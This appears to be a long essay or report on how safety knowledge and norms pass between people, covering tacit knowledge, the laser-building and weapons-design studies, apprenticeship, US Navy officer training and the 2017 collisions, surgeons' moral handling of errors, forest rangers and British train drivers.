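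Ludwig Wittgenstein's writings on mathematics suggest a related difficulty with learning from examples, which Collins (1974) illustrates in *The TEA Set* with the letter "x" in algebra. The letter usually means the same thing in chalk, in print or in speech, and on any day of the week. But a capital X may mean something else, and x can stand for different quantities in two equations even though mathematicians use it the same way in both. Anyone who tries to write down all the rules ends up with something like a list of every past use, which cannot guide the next one. By the same reasoning, a complete record of the occasions when sailors rightly halted operations would not settle whether tonight's situation is similar in the ways that matter.

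The regress argument shows that applying a rule always requires some judgement, but not how much. The hard-hat rule requires far less than "drive safely" does. Whether people need ten minutes or ten years of experience to apply a particular safety code is an empirical question.

### Is knowing how a kind of knowing that?

In 2001 Stanley and Timothy Williamson challenged both the regress and Ryle's distinction. On their reading, the regress needs two premises: that people use know-how whenever they act, and that they must contemplate a fact before using their knowledge of it. They argued that the first premise is plausible only for intentional actions. A clown who tumbles on purpose uses his knowledge of how to tumble, but a clumsy person who trips does not. The second premise may be true only if people can contemplate a fact unintentionally, as when a driver brakes at a red light without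 deciding to think about it. Such contemplation requires no know-how, so the regress stops after one step.

Defenders of the argument have restated it so that it doesn't depend on intentional action. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they point out that a driver who remembers to check the blind spot while reversing acts intelligently even if she did not intend to remember. Someone who knows many maxims can likewise be good or bad at remembering the right one. If that also takes know-how, and know-how is only knowledge of further facts, the regress starts again. Supporters of Stanley and Williamson reply that the driver's check is evidence of her know-how but is not guided by it. *Problems with Intellectualism*, a paper about Stanley's later book, argues that automatic mechanisms cannot both end the regress and explain skilled action.

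The rebuilt version of the regress argument is more relevant to safety than the original, because staff who know hundreds of rules often have to notice which one matters. This version remains disputed, and Stanley has also argued that any regress that threatens his view threatens Ryle's too.

Stanley and Williamson claim that knowing how to do something means knowing, of some way of doing it, that it is a way to do it. An obvious objection is that someone could know this and still lack the skill. Suppose an instructor points at a swimmer and truthfully tells a beginner, "That is a way in which you could swim too." The beginner now knows a fact about how to swim, but would drown if thrown into the pool. Stanley and Williamson's supporters usually reply that to know how to swim, the beginner must grasp this fact under a "practical mode of presentation", which differs from learning it by watching.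 Critics find this notion obscure, and some suspect that it brings know-how back under another name.

Whether all know-how is knowledge of facts matters less to someone writing a safety manual than it first appears to. Even if Stanley and Williamson are right that it is, the swimming case shows that a person can be told the fact, believe it and still be unable to act on it, so their theory does not imply that reading is enough.

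Collins's division of tacit knowledge raises a more practical objection to relying on it. If much of it has simply not been put into words yet, an organisation could write it down with some effort. His first study, of laboratories trying to build a new laser, provides evidence for both sides.

### Building a laser from publications

In early 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. It was neither large nor very expensive, and anyone who had built one before could put together the simplest version in a few days. In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, by asking at each laboratory for the names of others. He interviewed their members in depth, and later visited five North American laboratories involved in passing on the technique. The laser suited his study because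 it was easy to tell whether a laboratory had built one that worked.

Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried and the sources included unpublished reports. Those who succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had exchanged staff with one. Of the 12 main transfers of information he traced, four involved someone moving for a long period. People also told him of two failed attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built the device.

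Secrecy was part of the explanation. A member of the Canadian laboratory said that published articles gave enough detail to prove the achievement but never enough for others to repeat it. British laboratories feared competition, and some answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. Collins later accepted that much of the builders' tacit knowledge was relational, meaning that it could in principle have been made explicit. The study is therefore strong evidence that the publications of the time were insufficient, but much weaker evidence that no publication could have been sufficient.

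Secrecy is only part of the explanation, because the successful builders did not always know what mattered. A member of the Canadian laboratory recognised from experience that another group's laser depended on the inductance of its transformer, which people then thought insignificant. In another case, a laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. One group found this impossible. Another British group built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape from templates, and an American group built one with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

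A conscientious operator writing a safety manual may have the same trouble. He can write down everything he believes is important and still leave out the habit that keeps the plant safe, or insist on a precaution that makes no difference. Later authors published a much fuller article on the laser, with scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers. An American laboratory trying to follow it first telephoned the authors to check the tolerances, then changed the electrode material. Collins did not yet know whether that attempt would succeed. He also warned that he had chosen an unusually favourable case, a new experimental field in which few scientists had learned the relevant skills as apprentices.

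In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, Collins (2001) reports a later case in which Western scientists took about 20 years to repeat Russian measurements of a property of sapphire. He attributes at least part of the delay to a failure to pass on tacit knowledge of how to make the measurements.

### Judgement in nuclear weapons design

Nuclear weapons are a harder test, because governments have spent heavily on recording how to make them. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that the written record is incomplete without people who can use it. Their study, reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), combines the history of weapons programmes with interviews, limited to unclassified matters, of nearly fifty current or retired members of weapons laboratories.

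When the United States set up the Los Alamos laboratory in 1943, the basic idea of an atomic bomb and much of the nuclear physics were already known. The first plans were for fewer than fifty staff, including secretaries, but within three years the technical staff numbered about 3,000. The laboratory grew partly because of a decision to purify plutonium on site, but also because most of the practical tasks were harder than the physicists expected. This shows how much work can remain between a theory and a working device. It is weaker evidence about tacit knowledge, since the staff could put much of what they discovered into reports.

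The interviews show that designers still relied on what they called judgement, even though by the 1980s they had computer programs of up to a million lines. This judgement was a feel for which parts of a program to trust and which small changes would matter. One designer had tried to put this knowledge into a classified textbook but gave up because the subject was "too dynamic". Another estimated that a newcomer with the right scientific background needed five years to become useful.

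Factory staff also deferred to the designers' judgement. Parts often received small nicks and scratches, most of them harmless, and discarding or fully testing every damaged part would have cost too much. The factories therefore asked the designers to decide whether the damage mattered. In the late 1980s, designers at the Livermore laboratory handled about 150 to 200 such requests a month for each weapon system.

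MacKenzie and Spinardi give reasons for caution about this testimony. Some of it came from people who opposed a ban on nuclear tests and had an interest in presenting their experience as irreplaceable. Most of those who gave it had worked on sophisticated designs with little margin for error, and simpler weapons may need less judgement. MacKenzie and Spinardi therefore also looked at how the ability to design weapons had spread. The Soviet and British programmes both began by trying to reproduce an American design, but their work was closer to reinvention than to copying.

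Another of their cases is less convincing. Cleared staff at Livermore could consult Los Alamos's diagrams and data, and their first two tests, in 1953, still failed badly. But Livermore had chosen not to copy Los Alamos's designs, so the failures are weak evidence that the documents would not have been enough.

Neither study is about safety norms, which are in one respect harder to pass on than the skill of building a laser or a weapon. Builders who had missed something soon found out, because the device did not work. A crew that has learned only part of a safety norm may run a plant for years without an accident and believe it has learned all of it.

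### Two crews

Imagine two crews taking turns to run the same chemical plant. Members of the manual crew know every document by heart, but they have never worked together or run a plant. The experienced crew has run this one together for 15 years without any manuals. Each would tend to miss different faults:

| Fault | Manual crew | Experienced crew |
|---|---|---|
| Over ten years, a tank's usual pressure has crept above the safe limit | Notices, because the reading exceeds the written limit | Misses it, because the reading looks normal |
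| A pump sounds rough, though every gauge is within its limits | Misses it, because no limit has been crossed | Notices the change in sound |
| A rarely used valve can mix two chemicals that explode, as happened forty years ago | Notices, because the manual has a warning | Misses it, unless someone has heard the story |
| A colleague who always confirms that he has closed a valve stays silent | Misses it, because nobody knows his habits | Notices the silence and checks |

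The manual crew does better with hazards that are measurable or too rare for anyone present to remember. The experienced crew does better with faults that appear as a change from the usual, including in how a colleague behaves. Either crew could miss a fault that is new to both the manual's writers and the experienced crew. The experienced crew might at least sense that something was wrong, but they might also dismiss it as one of the plant's familiar quirks.

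The example cannot show which crew is safer overall, because that depends on which faults are common and how much harm each would do. It also exaggerates the difference between the crews. By the regress argument, the manual crew must already have some unwritten competence, or it could not match a sentence in the manual to a valve on the wall. The veterans may also have learned some of their habits from colleagues who had read a manual.

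### How much of a safety norm a text can carry

A safety norm usually includes a threshold, a sense of when something is abnormal, a decision to stop and an understanding of whom to tell. The threshold is the easiest to write down if it concerns something measurable. For example, one sentence can state that air traffic controllers must keep aircraft five miles apart. Controllers still need skill to maintain that distance, and the figure itself can be badly chosen, as it was for the laser electrodes, which were needlessly precise. Where there is nothing to measure, as with "too tired to operate", a text can give examples but cannot set an exact threshold.

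An organisation can also list whom to tell, by role and telephone number. Most of what such a list leaves out concerns working relationships, such as which manager actually answers at three in the morning. Staff could add this if they thought of it, but they may be reluctant to record which supervisors listen.

Written rules can only partly determine when someone should stop work. A code can give a junior employee the authority to do so and list conditions in which she must. When those conditions are only half met, she has to weigh the danger against the drawbacks of stopping, and no list can settle that. Like the sailors on the flight deck, she will also consider how superiors treated others who stopped.

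The sense that something is abnormal is the hardest kind of tacit knowledge to put in writing. A text can list known warning signs, and engineers can install alarms for some of them. Instruments may eventually replace some bodily skills too, although in one bonding process for nuclear warheads, the makers found no instrument as good as the human eye at spotting when a metal surface was clean. But newcomers have to learn from the group how much irregularity counts as normal. The weapons factories partly solved this problem for nicks and scratches. Instead of trying to write down which damage mattered, they required staff to report it to someone who could tell, so the person on the spot only had to notice it.

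## Training and apprenticeship

New staff learn how much irregularity counts as normal mainly by working next to people who already know. Most hazardous trades use some form of apprenticeship, in which newcomers do real work under supervision and take on more as colleagues come to trust them. Classroom courses, manuals and simulators usually come before or alongside the apprenticeship.

### From watching to working alone

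Suppose a new operator joins the night shift at a chemical plant. For the first few weeks she mostly follows an experienced colleague on his rounds and learns which noises and smells he ignores and which make him stop. He then gives her small jobs, such as reading gauges or draining a tank, where he can fix a mistake before it does harm. When she does a job badly, he corrects her on the spot, while she can still see what went wrong.

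In quiet hours, a new operator's colleagues tell her about the night when someone opened the wrong valve. From the story she learns the reason for a rule that had seemed unnecessary, and learns about a hazard she may never meet herself. Later, a colleague asks her to talk him through an emergency shutdown, and lets her run the unit while he watches. Once a senior operator certifies that she can run it alone, the rest of the shift rely on her readings without checking them, and the next newcomer starts following her on her rounds.

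Jean Lave and Etienne Wenger gave the best-known account of how apprentices learn in 1991, and called it "legitimate peripheral participation". Newcomers participate by doing part of the group's real work. Their part is peripheral because it is small at first and mistakes in it do little harm. It is legitimate because the group accepts them as future members. In their account, learning a trade and becoming a member of the group are the same process, so newcomers pick up the group's standards along with its skills.

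Lave and Wenger based the account on existing studies of five groups, including tailors in Liberia and butchers in American supermarkets. The tailors' apprentices began with hems and buttons and learned to cut cloth last, although it is the first step in making a garment. Unlike a crooked hem, which an apprentice can unpick, a wrong cut cannot be undone. The butchers' apprentices did worse because some stores kept them at a wrapping machine, where they could not see experienced butchers cutting meat and learned little except wrapping. An organisation can therefore call someone an apprentice without giving them much chance to learn the trade.

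Lave and Wenger offered a way of analysing how people learn, and did not present it as a teaching method for organisations to adopt. They also did not test whether people who learn a dangerous job through apprenticeship have fewer accidents.

### Building sites, high steel and air traffic control

Silvia Gherardi and Davide Nicolini applied similar ideas to safety in *Learning the Trade* (2002), an ethnographic study of a novice on an Italian building site. They argued that people learn safety as part of learning to build, rather than as a separate subject. For example, someone who learns to guide a load from a crane also learns where not to stand. In earlier work with Francesca Odella, they had used the term "situated curriculum" for what a particular workplace gives newcomers the chance to learn. This curriculum is unwritten and depends on which jobs come up and who is there to work with,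 so a novice who arrives after the scaffolding is finished may not learn how to put it up safely.

If Gherardi and Nicolini are right, managers cannot simply move safety knowledge from one site to another, because much of it is specific to how a particular group works. Their study shows in detail how one novice learned, but it cannot show whether that person would have learned more or less from a good course.

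Other newcomers also have to learn how to behave when they are afraid. In *Learning Real Feelings* (1977), the sociologist Jack Haas described his time as a participant observer among ironworkers putting up the steel frame of a tall building. The men looked fearless walking along narrow beams, but Haas found that they were afraid and had learned to hide it. They treated visible fear as a sign that a man might endanger those around him. Experienced workers teased and insulted apprentices, partly to see whether they could control themselves, since an apprentice who lost his temper on the ground might also panic on a beam.

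The teasing tested whether an apprentice could stay steady, which a written exam could not do, and each man's life depended partly on the steadiness of the others. But it may have discouraged apprentices from admitting that a task was beyond them or saying that a beam looked unsafe. Haas's study explains why the ironworkers valued composure, but it cannot show whether hiding fear prevented more accidents than it caused.

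Air traffic controllers train more formally. Trainees handle real aircraft while a qualified controller sits beside them and can take over at any moment, and they must qualify separately for each position they will work. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied this work for her book *Dead Reckoning* (2021). According to the American Sociological Association's section on organisations, occupations and work (OOW Section, 2022), she drew on archives and on fieldwork at four air traffic facilities.

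Vaughan argues that controllers acquire a stock of mental, physical and emotional practices through training and experience, and draw on it from moment to moment as conditions change. For example, to keep aircraft the required five miles apart, they have to see which two of the many symbols moving on a screen will come too close if nobody acts. *The air traffic control system and ethno-cognition* (2023), a review of the book, reports that Vaughan learned to see the sky as a trained controller does during her long fieldwork. The review compares this with Polanyi's description of a beginner in radiology, who gradually learns to read X-ray images.

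She concludes that the system's safety depends on having enough experienced controllers, and opposes cutting their numbers to save money. Her observations are good evidence that controllers use skills no manual contains, but weaker evidence of how much those skills contribute to the safety record, because radar, procedures and warning equipment also keep aircraft apart. Staff cuts could also leave fewer qualified people with time to train newcomers, although a facility might not notice the effect on training until its older controllers retired.

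### Comparing training methods

To find out which kinds of training work best, Michael Burke and colleagues combined the results of 95 studies of safety training in 2006. The studies had almost 21,000 participants between them. Burke and colleagues sorted the training by how "engaging" it was, by which they meant how actively trainees took part:

- The least engaging methods were lectures, pamphlets and videos.
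- Moderately engaging methods included programmed instruction, in which trainees work through material in steps and get feedback on their answers.
- The most engaging methods were hands-on training and behavioural modelling, in which trainees watch someone do a task correctly, practise it and discuss how they did.

All three kinds of training improved workers' behaviour. Workers learned more from the more engaging methods, and accidents, injuries and illnesses also fell more with these methods. Burke and colleagues took the results as a challenge to the growing use of passive computer-based courses.

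Most of the evidence came from non-randomised studies, and the comparison between training methods drew on studies of different jobs and workers. Employers who pay for hands-on training may also take more care over safety in other ways. A 2012 review of randomised trials by Robson and colleagues found strong evidence that safety training changes behaviour, but too little evidence to say whether it reduces injuries. Injuries are rare, so a trial has to follow a great many workers to detect a difference.

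"The Dread Factor", a later paper by Burke and colleagues, found that engaging training methods had a clear advantage where the hazards were severe, such as fires and explosions, and little advantage where they were mild. One possible reason is that a vivid exercise makes trainees think about what could happen to them, which matters most when the harm could be serious.

These results support practice with feedback, which is a large part of a good apprenticeship. They are less useful for judging informal learning on the job, because in behavioural modelling a trainer chooses a correct demonstration and sets aside time to correct the trainee. A newcomer on a busy site watches whoever is there and may get no correction.

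### The US Navy's training by compact disc

The US Navy found out how much this difference matters when it closed a school for new officers. For most of the Navy's history, officers had learned largely at sea. David Farragut, later its first admiral, went to sea at nine and commanded a captured ship at twelve (Robinson 2008, *Initial Training of Surface Warfare Officers*). In 1975 the Navy introduced a course on land for new surface warfare officers, who run its surface ships, including in combat. By 2002 they spent six months at a school in Newport, Rhode Island, learning basics such as navigation, seamanship and engineering before joining a ship.

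On 29 December 2002, Vice Admiral Timothy LaFleur announced that new officers would go straight to their ships. They would study lessons on compact discs at their own pace and learn the practical work on board. Once they had qualified to take charge of the bridge at sea, they would go to Newport for three weeks, then return to their ships for final qualification.

*Navy Re-Engineers Surface Warfare Training* (Goodwin, 2003), an official news release, described the new programme as "apprenticeship-style training". Each officer was to have a mentor throughout. One training official cited studies in which practical on-the-job training gave better results, and expected the Navy's own figures to confirm a significant improvement. The developers finished the project in under a year, when it would normally have taken at least 18 months. The first 92 officers joined their ships in January 2003, and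 the Navy expected to train roughly a thousand a year.

The Navy also wanted to save money and qualify officers sooner. *An Assessment of the Effectiveness of Computer-based Training* (Bowman, Crawford and Mehay, 2009) reports that the time from the start of training to full qualification fell from about 24 months to 16. But new officers now had to study while doing a full-time job, since they took charge of a division of sailors soon after they arrived. Bowman and colleagues found no earlier research on compulsory distance courses taken on top of normal work.

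Interviews in May 2008 covered 17 officers who had reached the three-week course at Newport. Fourteen disliked the computer lessons, and the other three thought them merely acceptable. One officer admitted cheating to get through, and another said that anyone who made time for the lessons looked as if they were hiding in their cabin. Of the 15 who answered a question about mentors, 12 had none. One had been given a mentor who only showed him round the ship. All six officers whose captains held regular classes for them found the classes very helpful.

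Thirteen of the 14 officers asked how to improve the training wanted new officers to attend the school before joining a ship. They felt embarrassed to be leading sailors without knowing the job. Six captains who had commanded ships made similar criticisms and said the people helping new officers often had little more experience themselves.

The sample of seventeen was small, and Bowman and colleagues noticed that the trainees had already discussed some of these ideas with each other. Trainees can also dislike a course and still learn from it. The researchers therefore analysed the test results of 733 officers who arrived at Newport between June 2007 and March 2008. Pass rates varied with the officers' kind of ship and its home port, even after allowing for differences in their education and background. Officers from cruisers, destroyers and frigates were less likely to pass. Most of the differences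 between groups had disappeared by the end of the three-week course.

This suggests that how much a new officer learned depended partly on the ship, as one would expect if some captains organised training and others left officers to manage alone. But the test covered only the content of the discs, not everything an officer needs to know. The data also included no officers from the old six-month course, so they cannot show whether the new system was worse, or by how much.

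The programme resembled the apprenticeship of the butchers kept at the wrapping machine. Officers were surrounded by the work they had to learn, but many had nobody with time to teach them. The failure is therefore stronger evidence against assuming that experienced staff will teach newcomers without being given time for it than against learning at sea. It also suggests that classroom teaching makes the first months on board more useful, because an officer who knows the basic terms and commands can follow what the bridge crew are doing.

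The Navy brought back classroom teaching in stages. In 2008 it decided to make all new officers attend a four-week course in San Diego or Norfolk immediately after reporting to their ships. *Circles in Surface Warfare Training*, an article from the Center for International Maritime Security, calls the 2003 switch to computer-based training a failure and reports that the Navy ended it in 2012. Basic and advanced courses for division officers replaced it.

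### The collisions of 2017

In June 2017 the destroyer USS *Fitzgerald* collided with a container ship off Japan, and in August another destroyer, USS *John S. McCain*, collided with a tanker near Singapore. Seventeen sailors died. The evidence for a direct link between the accidents and the school's closure in 2003 is weak, although some people have connected them. The computer lessons had ended five years before the collisions, so the newest officers had attended the basic course that replaced them. The collisions led people to question that course as well.

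An indirect link is possible, because officers who had started with the discs were by then senior enough to supervise others and could have passed on gaps in their own knowledge. To establish this, investigators would have to trace particular mistakes on the two ships to how particular officers had trained. The National Transportation Safety Board blamed the *McCain* collision on insufficient training and inadequate bridge procedures, and attributed both to the Navy's poor oversight. However, the ship's steering controls had confused the crew, and a general course for new officers would not necessarily have covered those controls.

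The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has focused on whether the Navy knows if its training works. In November 2019, USNI News' *GAO Report on Surface Warfare Officer Training* carried a report whose title called for action to evaluate the Navy's changes to officer training. GAO's later report *Navy Readiness* found that the way the Navy commissions surface warfare officers limits their opportunities to train aboard ships. A ship has limited hours at sea, so the more trainees it carries, the less practice each gets on the bridge.

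GAO also found that surface warfare officers preferred specialised careers to the current generalist path by four to one, believing that specialising would prepare them better for their duties. It criticised the Navy for not periodically evaluating such alternatives. Officers' opinions do not show which path is safer, but the same criticism applies to the 2003 change. The Navy replaced its school for all new officers at once, so it could not compare officers who had attended the school with others who joined their ships at the same time without attending.

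### Learning the shortcuts as well

The main objection to apprenticeship is that newcomers copy their supervisors' bad habits along with their skills. They cannot yet tell which habits matter, like the trainee anaesthetists who mostly did what the consultant in the room wanted. Bowman and colleagues warned that training aboard a busy ship can decline into "a mimicking exercise". Most officers who train others have had no instruction in teaching, and some have bad habits of their own. Bowman and colleagues quote one officer who had relied on a slightly more senior colleague. The colleague simply told the officer what to do and what not to do. The officer later learned to work things out alone, but was never sure of having learned the right things.

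Helen Lingard and colleagues found evidence of the same problem in construction. For *Situated Learning* (2022), they interviewed 30 apprentices and 11 supervisors in Australia about how the two groups talked to each other. They concluded that supervisors influenced what apprentices learned about risk and how much risk they accepted at work. Classroom safety training might therefore not be enough to make apprentices work safely on site.

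Lingard, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Conversations about life, health, and safety*, quote one of these interviews, with a plumbing apprentice. When someone asked her to grind a piece of metal, she would want to fetch her safety glasses first, but she was told that it was "only one cut" and she would be all right. She already knew the rule. From the remark, she learned that people on this site did not expect her to follow it for a short job, although any cut can send a fragment into someone's eye.

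The interviews show how an apprentice can learn a shortcut, but not how often this happens or how many injuries it causes. Other newcomers get little guidance of any kind. In a British survey by the Institute for Employment Studies, over half of apprentices said they were sometimes left unsupervised, and fewer than half of learners said their supervisor gave them any health and safety instruction. Around a fifth said they had received no safety induction at work.

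An organisation can make newcomers less likely to copy bad habits by having them learn from several people and having someone other than their usual supervisor test them. *Navigation Training in the Navy*, a set of slides by Parrott, describes a US Navy training sequence from classroom lessons through individual and team simulators to a one-to-one evaluation. An examiner who did not train the officer may notice a habit that the officer's shipmates no longer see. But a simulator can only show that someone knows how to do a task properly, and the same person may still take a shortcut on a real site if everyone else does.

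Lingard and colleagues built a computer game to help apprentices speak up. Players choose how apprentices and supervisors respond to each other in three difficult situations, based on events that apprentices had described in interviews. Before playing, 294 apprentices completed a survey, and 189 completed another a month later. Most had initially rated their own communication so highly that there was little room for improvement. In the direct comparison of the two surveys, only their confidence in talking to supervisors about work tasks rose significantly.

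A further analysis found that, after the game, apprentices' confidence was more closely related to whether they said they spoke up about safety than it had been before. This is hopeful, but the study had no control group and relied on the apprentices' own reports. The game was also aimed mainly at the people with the least power on a building site. Even if they become more confident about asking for safety glasses, they still depend on supervisors to let them get a pair. In earlier research that Lingard and colleagues cite, supervisors intent on finishing a job sometimes silenced young workers who raised safety concerns.

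## Shared moral understanding of safety

The plumbing apprentice learned on site that nobody would blame her for grinding metal without safety glasses. A group has a shared moral understanding of safety when its members agree on what counts as a breach of safety duty, who must answer for it, and what counts as an honest mistake.

People can agree on the facts about a hazard without sharing a moral understanding of safety. Two operators may both think that a leaking valve could start a fire, yet disagree about whether a colleague did wrong by leaving it for the next shift. Loyalty to the company also differs from a shared moral understanding, since a loyal employee may hide a fault to save the company a fine. Fear of punishment can make people careful while a supervisor is watching, but it also gives them a reason to conceal mistakes.

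In practice these motives are hard to separate. An operator who reports her own error may act partly from conscience and partly because she expects someone to find out. Cases where the motives conflict are the most informative, such as when staff refuse an order even though obeying would have benefited them.

### Which errors surgeons forgive

The American sociologist Charles Bosk spent 18 months in the 1970s among surgical residents, who are qualified doctors training to be surgeons. A surgeon writing for the Association for Academic Surgery identifies the hospital as the University of Chicago's. Bosk, in *Forgive and Remember* (1979), distinguished four kinds of error by how the senior surgeons, called attendings, responded to them:

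- In a technical error, a surgeon works conscientiously but lacks the skill the task requires. A row of stitches might leak, for example.
- In a judgemental error, a surgeon chooses the wrong treatment, such as an operation that the patient is too frail to survive. Attendings make most of these errors because they make most of the decisions.
- In a normative error, a surgeon fails in a duty that all surgeons share. A resident might not check on a patient, or might hide a complication from the attending.
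- In a quasi-normative error, a resident departs from one attending's personal way of doing things, which that attending treats as a duty.

The kind of error does not depend on how badly the patient was harmed. Attendings would forgive a resident whose clumsy stitching had serious consequences if the resident reported it promptly and did not keep repeating it. A resident who claimed to have examined a patient but had not was in much greater trouble, even if the patient was fine. Attendings can teach a resident to stitch better, but they cannot watch residents all night, so they depend on what residents tell them and cannot safely supervise one who lies.

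Residents learned this line mainly from how attendings reacted. On ward rounds they saw which mistakes led to advice and which led to anger. At meetings about deaths and complications, they heard attendings take the blame for bad results, a ritual that Bosk called putting on the hair shirt. This showed residents that a surgeon could admit a failure and keep the respect of colleagues. Attendings also decided which residents advanced in their training, and a reputation for dishonesty counted heavily against a candidate.

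The quasi-normative errors show how hard the line could be to learn. A resident scolded for using the wrong dressing may not know whether he has broken a rule of surgery or merely annoyed the attending. The German trainee anaesthetists faced a similar problem with their consultants' unwritten rules. In a later commentary for AHRQ PSNet, an American patient-safety website, Bosk recalled one surgeon who publicly abused residents when their performance fell short of his standards. A resident who has seen this happen over a clumsy stitch has a reason to conceal a similar mistake. Attendings also had far more power to judge residents than residents had to judge them, so the shared understanding was enforced less strictly on attendings.

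Bosk's fieldwork is good evidence that surgeons at this hospital drew a moral line and that trainees learned it on the wards. It does not show that the line made patients safer, because he did not compare their outcomes with those of patients elsewhere.

### Shared premises and the forest rangers

Karl Weick argued that agreement of this sort could ease Perrow's dilemma between central control and local discretion. In *Organizational culture as a source of high reliability* (1987), he proposed that an organisation could let people decide for themselves if it first taught them to share premises, the things they take as settled before starting to decide. Suppose operators at two distant pumping stations have both learned to treat an unexplained reading as a real fault until someone proves otherwise. Each will shut down a suspect pump without asking headquarters, and headquarters can predict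 that they will.

Rules and hierarchy also make conduct uniform, but Weick thought they required a good deal of surveillance, while shared premises did not. He recommended storytelling to pass these premises on. According to *Decision Dynamics in Two High Reliability Military Organizations*, even men at the lowest levels on aircraft carriers can make important decisions, and the duty to halt flight operations is one example.

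Weick drew his examples from air traffic control and NASA, and he did not test whether organisations with more widely shared premises had fewer accidents. People can also share a bad premise, such as the belief that a certain alarm is always false. Leaders cannot get people to share a premise simply by announcing it. Sutcliffe, Paine and Pronovost (2017), in *Re-examining high reliability*, argue that when leaders' words and actions differ, employees infer the organisation's real values from the discrepancy.

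Herbert Kaufman had already studied a similar combination of central control and local decisions in *The Forest Ranger* (1960), his book on the US Forest Service. Rangers fought fires, managed commercial use of the forests and provided for visitors, usually far from colleagues and superiors. They lived among people who wanted things from the forest, including companies hoping to exploit it, and could easily have begun to put their neighbours' wishes ahead of the Service's. Kaufman visited five rangers in different parts of the country and found that they still carried out the Service's policies very consistently.

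The Service's manual was part of the reason. It set out the steps for each situation that rangers were likely to meet, which Kaufman called "preformed" decisions. The ranger then had only to decide which category a situation belonged to, but by the regress argument a manual cannot make that judgement for its reader. Kaufman thought rangers needed both the will and the ability to conform, and that the Service tried to recruit men who had both. Most were trained foresters, who had learned similar ideas about the care of forests before they joined.

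The Service reinforced this common background after rangers joined. Talking About Organizations' *Administrative Behavior in Public Sector*, a podcast's summary of the book, says that the Service regularly moved rangers to new districts so that they would not become too attached to local interests. The Service also made them keep detailed journals, which superiors could check for departures from the manual. Hendee (1962), in *Organization and Management in the Forest Service*, an official summary of the manual, covers inspections, audits and transfers. The written code therefore helped to organise the experiences that shaped the rangers.

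Kaufman's study shows how a code and a shared professional formation can work together, but it covered only five rangers in one agency, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Kaufman also did not set out to judge whether the agency's policies were good. In *Let's Look Again*, a reply to a critic, Kaufman (2017) recalled his warning about "the hazards of managerial success". The concern was that an agency whose staff agree so completely may struggle to adapt when conditions change, and he thought later events had justified it.

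### Train drivers who work alone

British train drivers spend their shifts alone in a cab and work for many different companies, unlike surgeons, who work in sight of each other, and the rangers, who all had the same employer. *The eyes and ears of the railway* (Fisher and Chung, 2026) draws on 46 interviews with drivers and managers, and on observation of driver training.

The companies pay fines for delays they cause, so they have a financial reason to keep trains moving. Each company's controllers can press a driver to set off again after a problem. One driver was at a platform late at night when staff told him that a distressed woman was threatening to jump in front of his train. Controllers rang every ten minutes to ask whether he could move. He refused each time, asking whether they wanted to take responsibility if she jumped, and got home at three in the morning.

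Drivers often use the written rules to resist this pressure. One said that when controllers told him to take a faulty train into service, he asked them to confirm that they were instructing him to go against the rule book, and that they usually then went away to make a phone call. Another driver's doors had opened on the wrong side of the train, and control told him he could proceed. He rang the signaller, who works for the public body that runs the tracks and has less reason to worry about fines. The signaller agreed that the train should not continue, and they ended the service there.

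These drivers could cite the rule book, which control found hard to dismiss. But they still had to be willing to cite it, and they seem to have learned that willingness largely from other drivers. One driver said, "it's a driver thing, not a company thing." Experienced drivers teach new ones, and drivers stay in touch when they move between companies. They tell each other about near misses and pass on advice, such as to go slower when running late, because a driver cannot make up the time anyway.

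Drivers also applied the standards to themselves. One driver, upset by bullying at work, didn't notice that he was approaching a station. He braked too late, stopped a carriage's length past the platform and had to report himself to the signaller, which he called the "walk of shame". The phrase suggests that he cared what other drivers would think, although he would have found it hard to hide an overrun of that length.

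Fisher and Chung relied mainly on what people told them, and drivers have reason to present themselves as the passengers' protectors against profit-minded companies. They recruited many participants through other participants, who may have recommended people with similar views. Britain's railways have a very good safety record, but the study doesn't compare them with a railway where drivers lack this culture. It shows how an occupation can maintain its norms across many workplaces, but doesn't measure how many accidents those norms prevent.

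### Why stable conduct might need shared understanding

These studies suggest a general argument about what written codes need:

1. Every written code leaves some cases undecided, and its requirements sometimes conflict.
2. Staff still have to act in those cases. In doing so they are guided partly by what they expect their colleagues to respect or condemn.
3. A code does not settle what colleagues will respect or condemn. It can declare that they should support anyone who stops work, but they may still treat her as a nuisance.
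4. If colleagues condemn different things, staff will act differently in similar cases, and newcomers will learn conflicting lessons.
5. Conduct in the undecided cases will therefore be stable only if the group shares a moral understanding of safety.

The regress argument and ordinary conflicts between a timetable and a safety rule both support the first premise. The second premise is a psychological claim, and the evidence for it comes mostly from interviews and fieldwork. It is plausible for the train drivers and for Bosk's residents, but people also act from habit, tiredness or self-interest.

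The third premise is true only in the short run. A code can gradually change what people condemn, especially if managers act on it. A nurse who has seen the hospital back a colleague for stopping a surgeon may begin to think worse of nurses who stay silent.

Even if all the premises are true, the conclusion is only about whether conduct is stable. Stable conduct may be unsafe, as the ironworkers' agreement to hide their fear may have been.

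### Incentives and structure

A sceptic could reply that the right rewards, penalties and lines of authority would make conduct stable without moral agreement. The Forest Service inspected its rangers and read their journals. British train drivers are well paid and secure in their jobs, and 96 per cent belong to one of the country's most powerful unions. A driver who breaks the rules may lose his licence. Perhaps drivers refuse to move unsafe trains simply because moving them could put their jobs at greater risk than refusing.

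Fisher and Chung accept that the union's power probably helps drivers to challenge their employers. They also cite research by Kudo and Belzer on truck drivers, which found that better pay and benefits were associated with fewer dangerous incidents. Both points support the sceptic. A driver on an insecure contract might share all his colleagues' moral views and still do as control tells him.

Incentives explain less well how a driver decides what is unsafe. To reward or punish a decision that the code does not settle, someone must first judge whether it was right. If managers judge such decisions inconsistently, staff will be rewarded and punished inconsistently. A single inspector with steady views could judge every case alone, so moral agreement is not indispensable. But an inspector can review only the decisions that come to light, and must rely on staff to report the rest honestly.

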